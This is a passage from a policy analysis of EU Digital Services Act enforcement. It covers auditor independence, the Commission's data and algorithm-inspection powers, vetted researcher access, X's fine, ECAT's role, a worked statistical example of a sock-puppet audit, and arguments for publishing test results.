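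The Commission has to check for itself whether those benchmarks were demanding enough, whether the auditor's samples were representative, and whether the safeguards worked and still work. These checks make up most of the work of assessing systemic risk, so the audits are weakest there. KPMG counted 58 requests for information from the Commission under the DSA, and more of them concerned the systemic-risk rules in Articles 34 and 35 than any other subject.

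There is little documentary evidence that ECAT helps with any of this. The delegated regulation does not mention ECAT. Scott (2025), in *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks*, reports that the Commission and national regulators searched the first assessments and audits for recurrent risks, but this does not establish who did the technical reading. The clearest link is the JRC's Online Minors Protection Matrix, whose intended users include auditors.

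ECAT's staff have probably read at least some of the technical annexes, because their job is to inspect algorithms. They may also have advised on the rules for testing algorithms, which the Commission adopted six months after it launched the unit. Both points are inferences.

### Who pays the auditor and who sets the benchmark

The most common criticism of the system is that companies choose and pay their own auditors. X, for example, replaced FTI with BDO after FTI reached negative conclusions on systemic risk. X had already declined to follow FTI's recommendations, citing the Commission's open investigation, legal uncertainty and the risk that FTI's view would conflict with the Commission's eventual decision. The BDO audit that X (2025) published covers 24 August 2024 to 30 June 2025, and Albert notes that BDO gave no conclusion on duties where the Commission was investigating X.

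Changing auditors is legal and can protect independence. Companies do not always drop a critical auditor: Pornhub has used FTI two years running, although FTI reached a negative conclusion on minors each time. But X's switch gives audit firms reason to fear that criticism may lose them clients.

The Commission addresses this with independence rules and a ban on companies influencing the auditor's methods or conclusions. In *Auditing platforms under the DSA*, its response to the draft rules, the German think tank SNV asked for more clarity on how platforms should judge an auditor's independence. The final regulation gives examples of services that create a conflict of interest, but the company still checks whether the auditor is independent. A stronger system would have the Commission appoint the auditors and recover the cost from the companies, as it already recovers its supervision costs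 through a fee. This would probably require amending Article 37.

Auditors also have a reason for withholding conclusions during an investigation. The European Contact Group, an industry coalition that includes EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO, argues that the Commission may hold important evidence that the auditor has not seen. Albert suspects the firms also worry about liability if the Commission later disagrees with them.

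That worry is understandable, but the argument is weak. Auditors need to give reasonable assurance, not certainty, and they can report what their own evidence shows without predicting the Commission's decision, as FTI did for X. If other auditors keep refusing, audits will give the least scrutiny to the companies under the most suspicion. Albert wrote in December 2025 that the Commission had not formally addressed the practice. The Commission should tell auditors that an open investigation does not by itself justify a disclaimer.

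The lack of agreed benchmarks is a more understandable excuse. The law firm Slaughter and May points out that "addictive design" appears only in the law's non-binding preamble, not in Articles 34 and 35. Under the Commission's regulation, the company supplies the benchmarks and the auditor comments on them. KPMG takes the large number of comments on Articles 34 and 35 as a sign that auditors need more guidance.

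Guidance does seem to help. Scott and Jahangir found that most companies now compare their child protection measures with the Commission's 2025 guidelines on minors, which they had not done the year before. Auditors can hold a company to a standard it did not write on protecting minors, but they still have no equivalent for rabbit holes among adults or for scam advertising.

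## Obtaining data and testing the algorithm (Articles 40, 69 and 72)

A company writes its own risk assessment and supplies most of what its auditor reads. To check the assessment or the audit, the Commission must obtain the company's data or measure for itself what the service shows people. The *Digital Services Act* provides several powers for this, which are easy to confuse.

### Who can demand what

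| Article | Who can use it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 40(1) | The Commission and the coordinator in the company's country of establishment | Data needed to monitor and assess compliance |
| 40(3) | The Commission and the coordinator in the country of establishment | Explanations of how algorithms are designed, work and are tested |
| 40(4) | Vetted researchers, through the coordinator in the country of establishment | Non-public data for research on systemic risks and safeguards |
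| 40(12) | A wider group of researchers, including some at non-profits | Data already public on the service |
| 67 | The Commission | Information about a suspected breach, from the company or others likely to know |
| 68 | The Commission | Interviews with people who agree to them |
| 69 | The Commission | Inspections of premises, records, IT systems and algorithms |
| 72 | The Commission | Monitoring, including access to databases and algorithms |

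Under Article 40, the authorities can request data without suspecting a breach, as long as they give reasons and the data is necessary to monitor or assess compliance. *DSA Recital 96* gives examples, including data on the accuracy, functioning and testing of recommender systems.

Article 67 lets the Commission question a company, and others such as its auditor, about suspected breaches. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025), which fined X, describes an early use of this power. After X missed the August 2023 deadline for its first risk assessment, the Commission sent it questions about elections, and X submitted the assessment in September. In October the Commission sent X a request under Article 67 about its compliance with ten articles, and in December it opened proceedings.

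Interviews under Article 68 are voluntary, so they are most useful with people who want to talk, such as a former engineer who knows which documents the Commission should request. Inspections under Article 69 can be compulsory. Officials can enter the company's offices, copy records and require staff to explain the algorithms. But the Commission can't compel an inspection of an office in California, where many of the engineers may work. Remote access under Article 72 is probably more useful for studying a recommender system than an inspection in Dublin.

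Article 72 also lets the Commission appoint outside experts to help with monitoring and order a company to keep documents. A company that refuses a compulsory inspection or disobeys an order under Article 72 risks a fine of up to 1% of turnover. For breaching Article 40, the fine can reach 6%, because that article is one of the extra duties for very large services.

### What each kind of evidence can show

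In *Auditing Recommender Systems*, Meßmer and Degeling (2023) proposed organising an audit around specific risk scenarios. One scenario might be a teenager being recommended more and more body-image videos, which investigators could study in five main ways.

**Internal documents** include design papers, records of changes to the algorithm, and messages between engineers. They are the best evidence of what the company knew and intended. If managers ignored an engineer's warning that a safeguard was failing, investigators are unlikely to find out without these documents. But documents can be out of date or wrong, and a design paper does not prove that the finished system works as planned.

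**Logged data** record what the service showed real users and how they responded. Investigators with access to the logs could find out how many teenagers saw long runs of body-image videos, and whether a small group saw most of them. They could not easily tell how much of this viewing the algorithm caused, since some of those teenagers would have searched for the videos anyway.

**Company experiments**, or A/B tests, largely solve that problem. The company randomly gives some users a different version of the feed and compares the groups, so any systematic difference comes from the change. These experiments can involve millions of people, but the company chooses what to measure. It may have tracked viewing time for two weeks when the regulator wants to know about effects on sleep over a year. The Commission can ask for existing results, but the DSA does not expressly say that it can order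 a new experiment.

**Simulated accounts** let investigators test the feed without relying on the company. Investigators make the accounts behave in a set way and record the recommendations. The newsletter of the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency (2024) featured one such study, by Debbie Ging of Dublin City University and colleagues, who set up fake male accounts on YouTube Shorts and TikTok. All the accounts received male supremacist or other toxic content within 26 minutes, including those that had only looked for generic "male-interest" videos. Toxic content made up 61.5% of recommendations on YouTube Shorts and 34.7% on TikTok.

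Those striking results depend on how the researchers defined "toxic" and how the test accounts behaved. They also can't show how many real boys have a similar feed, because real boys, unlike the test accounts, get bored, follow their friends and watch football.

**Donated data** come from real people who download their history or install software that records what they see. Researchers can also survey the donors to compare what they saw with how they felt. But volunteers may differ from other users. A correlation between distressing videos and unhappiness also would not establish which came first, because an unhappy teenager may seek out such videos.

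Data collected from users can also expose gaps in a company's records that investigators could not find from the records alone. *What the EU’s X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (Fabbri, 2026) describes a French study of advertisements that X showed to a sample of users in 2023 and 2024. Only 58% of the advertisements were in X's public advertising repository, and the Commission's research supported this finding.

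### An invented test with 200 accounts

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose investigators create 200 accounts with the same stated age and country. They linger on body-image videos when using 100 of the accounts, chosen at random, and treat those videos like any others when using the rest. Reviewers then count the body-image videos among the next 500 recommendations each account receives, without knowing which group the account belongs to.

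On average, such videos make up 20% of the feed for accounts that linger and 5% for accounts that do not. The standard deviation across accounts is 10 percentage points in each group. The difference between the averages is 15 points, with a standard error of

√(10²/100 + 10²/100) ≈ 1.41 points.

Multiplying this by 1.96 gives a margin of about 2.8 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 12.2 to 17.8 points.

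This calculation treats the account as the unit of analysis because the recommendations within an account are not independent. The algorithm bases each one partly on what the account did before, so a single early video might lead to 300 more like it, which together are closer to one piece of evidence than to 300. Counting each group's 50,000 recommendations as separate observations would wrongly shrink the interval to about 14.6 to 15.4.

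The number of videos reviewed in the TikTok case, roughly 20,000, is by itself a poor guide to how precise the Commission's results are, because precision also depends on how many accounts the videos came from. Twenty videos from each of 1,000 accounts would usually be much better evidence than 2,000 videos from each of ten accounts.

Because the investigators assigned the accounts at random, they can conclude that lingering changed the feed. Simulated accounts can't show whether that change harms people's body image, so the investigators would also need evidence from real people, such as clinical research or a survey of data donors.

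The result would not prove a breach either, because any personalised feed shows people more of what they watch. A test of the safeguard would be more informative. Suppose another 100 accounts linger in the same way but press "not interested" on every body-image video, and the average share falls from 20% to 18%, again with a standard deviation of 10 points. The interval for the reduction runs from about −0.8 to 4.8 points. The button may do nothing, but it is unlikely to cut exposure by more than about five points, which may be enough for the Commission to show that the safeguard is weak. Investigators would need about 770 accounts per group to reduce the margin of error to one point.

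### How a vetted researcher gets data

Outside researchers can also do some of this work. Before the DSA, they depended on platforms' voluntary programmes for non-public data, according to *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) from Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish coordinator. They have been able to apply for such data under Article 40(4) since 29 October 2025, when the detailed rules took effect.

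Those rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 1.7.2025* (2025). Researchers can ask for data such as individual users' exposure histories, data used to personalise recommendations, and A/B test results. Companies should publish catalogues of the data they hold, but researchers may also request data not listed in them.

Suppose a psychologist at a Belgian university wants to know how often TikTok shows teenagers runs of body-image videos. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) describe most of the steps:

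1. The psychologist applies through an online portal, to either the Belgian coordinator or the Irish one, since TikTok's EU establishment is in Ireland. The application must show a link to a research organisation, independence from commercial interests, who is funding the project, why the data are necessary and how the team will protect them. The psychologist must also promise to publish the results free of charge.
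2. If the application goes to the Belgian coordinator, it makes an initial assessment and passes the file to Ireland, which takes the decision.
3. Within 80 working days, about 16 weeks, the Irish coordinator either sends TikTok a reasoned request or tells the psychologist why it can't. It can take longer if it gives reasons and a new date.
4. The request specifies how TikTok must provide access. TikTok might transmit the data, or the psychologist might have to analyse them in a secure environment without taking a copy.
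5. TikTok has 15 days to ask for changes, on the grounds that it does not have the data or that access would seriously endanger security or confidential information. It must propose an alternative, and the coordinator has another 15 days to decide. TikTok can also ask for mediation, but the coordinator doesn't have to agree to it.
6. TikTok provides the data with the documentation needed to understand them, such as codebooks and records of changes. It can't restrict which analytical tools the psychologist uses.

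According to ECAT's FAQs, commercial concerns should normally lead to a more secure form of access, so trade secrets do not automatically justify a refusal.

The process looks reasonable for exposure histories, which are extremely sensitive, but it is slow. Even without a dispute, the psychologist could wait four months for the request to go out and then spend months more on the analysis. TikTok might have changed its algorithm by then. The research could still improve future risk assessments, but it would rarely arrive in time for an urgent case.

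ECAT seems to have helped prepare these rules, since it reported in its newsletter that it was "informing the development of delegated acts" in the summer of 2024. But the national coordinators decide on applications. They may consult independent experts about how to provide access or whether to accept a company's changes, though it is unclear from the FAQs whether ECAT can be one of these experts.

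The FAQs have no figures on applications or approvals. The earliest applicants should have had an answer by about the end of February 2026, unless the coordinator needed more time. Coordinators must publish an overview of each reasoned request on the portal, so it should be possible to count successful applications, but not rejected ones.

### Public data and the fine on X

Access to public data under Article 40(12) is simpler in principle, because researchers apply directly to the company. It has also led to more enforcement. X's €120 million fine of December 2025 included €40 million for obstructing this access, according to Eunews. The rest was for its misleading blue checkmarks and its inadequate advertising repository.

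From August to November 2023, X had no dedicated process for researchers to request data. They could pay up to $5,000 for commercial access or email an address that X had not publicised. Fabbri reports that X later introduced an application form but approved nobody until 26 January 2024, and that by May it had rejected 95.8% of applications. It rejected some applicants only because they were based outside the EU, even though they were studying risks inside it. Successful applicants could collect a million posts a month for six months, which was a tenth of the monthly volume under Twitter's old academic programme.

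X also banned scraping, the automated collection of data from its pages. This matters for testing algorithms because a researcher who can download posts still doesn't know which posts X recommended to whom. The Commission considered independent data collection necessary for research into how X's recommender system works.

X argued that it had legitimate reasons to prohibit indiscriminate scraping and that the Commission had not provided guidance. The first argument has some merit. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2025) reports that platforms have been restricting access partly to stop rival AI developers from training on their data. But X could have made an exception for researchers who met the legal conditions. The lack of guidance might excuse a few mistaken rejections, but it hardly excuses a rejection rate of 95.8%.

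*Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026) describes a plan under which X will give eligible researchers free access, process applications faster and stop prohibiting them from scraping public data. The Board for Digital Services considered the overall plan insufficient, mainly because of weaknesses in how X would audit the changes. The Commission accepted it anyway in July 2026 after clarifying several points, and X has six months to carry it out.

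X has asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision. In September 2026 the US Justice Department applied to support X, accusing the Commission of trying to regulate American companies outside its jurisdiction, according to ABC News' *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (2026). The Commission said it had a solid case and plenty of evidence.

Other companies have had the same problem as X. AliExpress made commitments on public data in June 2025. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found Meta and TikTok in breach, saying their procedures and tools were burdensome and often left researchers with partial or unreliable data.

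If a company wrongly rejects a researcher's application, the researcher can complain to the Commission or a national coordinator. The Commission will not rule on the individual application, but it may act if complaints suggest a systemic breach. EU case law has not yet clarified whether individuals can sue very large platforms for breaking the DSA, according to Steve Peers's *Digital Services Act* summary.

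### ECAT's work on cases

ECAT made its clearest public statement about its casework in the same August 2024 newsletter, writing that its team had supported enforcement over the summer "by contributing to case investigations". It did not name the cases. The newsletter also covered the preliminary findings against X and the withdrawal of TikTok Lite's rewards, but only as Commission news.

In an interview, ECAT researcher Astrid Bertrand said she was gathering scientific evidence on social media addiction, especially the effects of particular design features and ways to reduce those effects. She was also working on recommender systems and self-harm. Eighteen months later, the Commission issued its preliminary findings on TikTok's addictive design. ECAT's research probably informed the case, since the subjects overlap closely, but nobody has publicly confirmed this.

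The newsletter also advertised a tender for contractors to help DSA case teams with market intelligence, evidence gathering and compliance monitoring, so ECAT may not have done all the technical work.

The decision against X did not require much algorithmic expertise. For example, the Commission timed X's advertising search and found that every report, even an empty one, took three minutes and 20 seconds because the tool first made 100 checks lasting two seconds each. The Commission also used X's replies, independent studies and interviews with experts, and it called the alleged infringements "self-explanatory".

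ECAT's skills would be more useful in the separate investigation of X's recommender system. In January 2025 the Commission demanded internal documents about the system and recent changes to it. It also ordered X to preserve documents about future changes until the end of the year and requested access to technical interfaces for studying content moderation and how accounts go viral. A year later, it extended the investigation to X's switch to a recommender system based on Grok. The Commission has not said publicly whether ECAT read the documents or helped decide what to test.

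### Should the Commission publish its test results?

The Commission applies a general presumption against disclosing the evidence it collects, including its requests for information. The US House Judiciary Committee first made the full decision against X public in January 2026. The Commission published it months later, according to MLex's *X's EU digital services law fine decision published*. Article 80 requires the Commission to publish its non-compliance decisions, with regard for confidential information, but not the inspection results behind them.

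Trade secrets justify some of this secrecy. Internal documents might reveal how heavily an algorithm weighs each signal, or describe a feature the company has not launched. But simulated accounts receive only what the service would show any user who behaved the same way, so the share of body-image videos in a test feed seems unlikely to be a trade secret.

The Commission justified secrecy in the TikTok case by saying that platforms could game its tests. This reason is more convincing, but the risk declines once a case is over, particularly if investigators choose new themes for the next one.

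The company's right of defence is mostly a reason to give it more information. X complained that the Commission's file was incomplete and objected to the data room, where a company's advisers inspect confidential evidence under restrictions. The Commission rejected these complaints. Such restrictions make sense for a competitor's secrets or for testimony from a researcher who fears retaliation, but much less for tests of the company's own service, because its engineers need the raw results to find mistakes.

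Publishing results early could also unfairly damage a company that later turns out to be right. However, the Commission already publicises its preliminary findings, so the company suffers much of that damage anyway, and outsiders cannot judge whether it is deserved.

Fabbri argues that the secrecy may come more from the Commission's antitrust habits than from any real danger of exposing business secrets, since other researchers could in principle have reproduced most of the evidence against X. The argument is persuasive in X's case, but less so in cases that depend on internal documents or users' viewing histories.

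The Commission could at least publish, alongside its preliminary findings, how many accounts it used, how many videos each one received, and the margin of error. These figures would let outsiders check whether the sample was large enough to support the findings, and they wouldn't help a company game the test.
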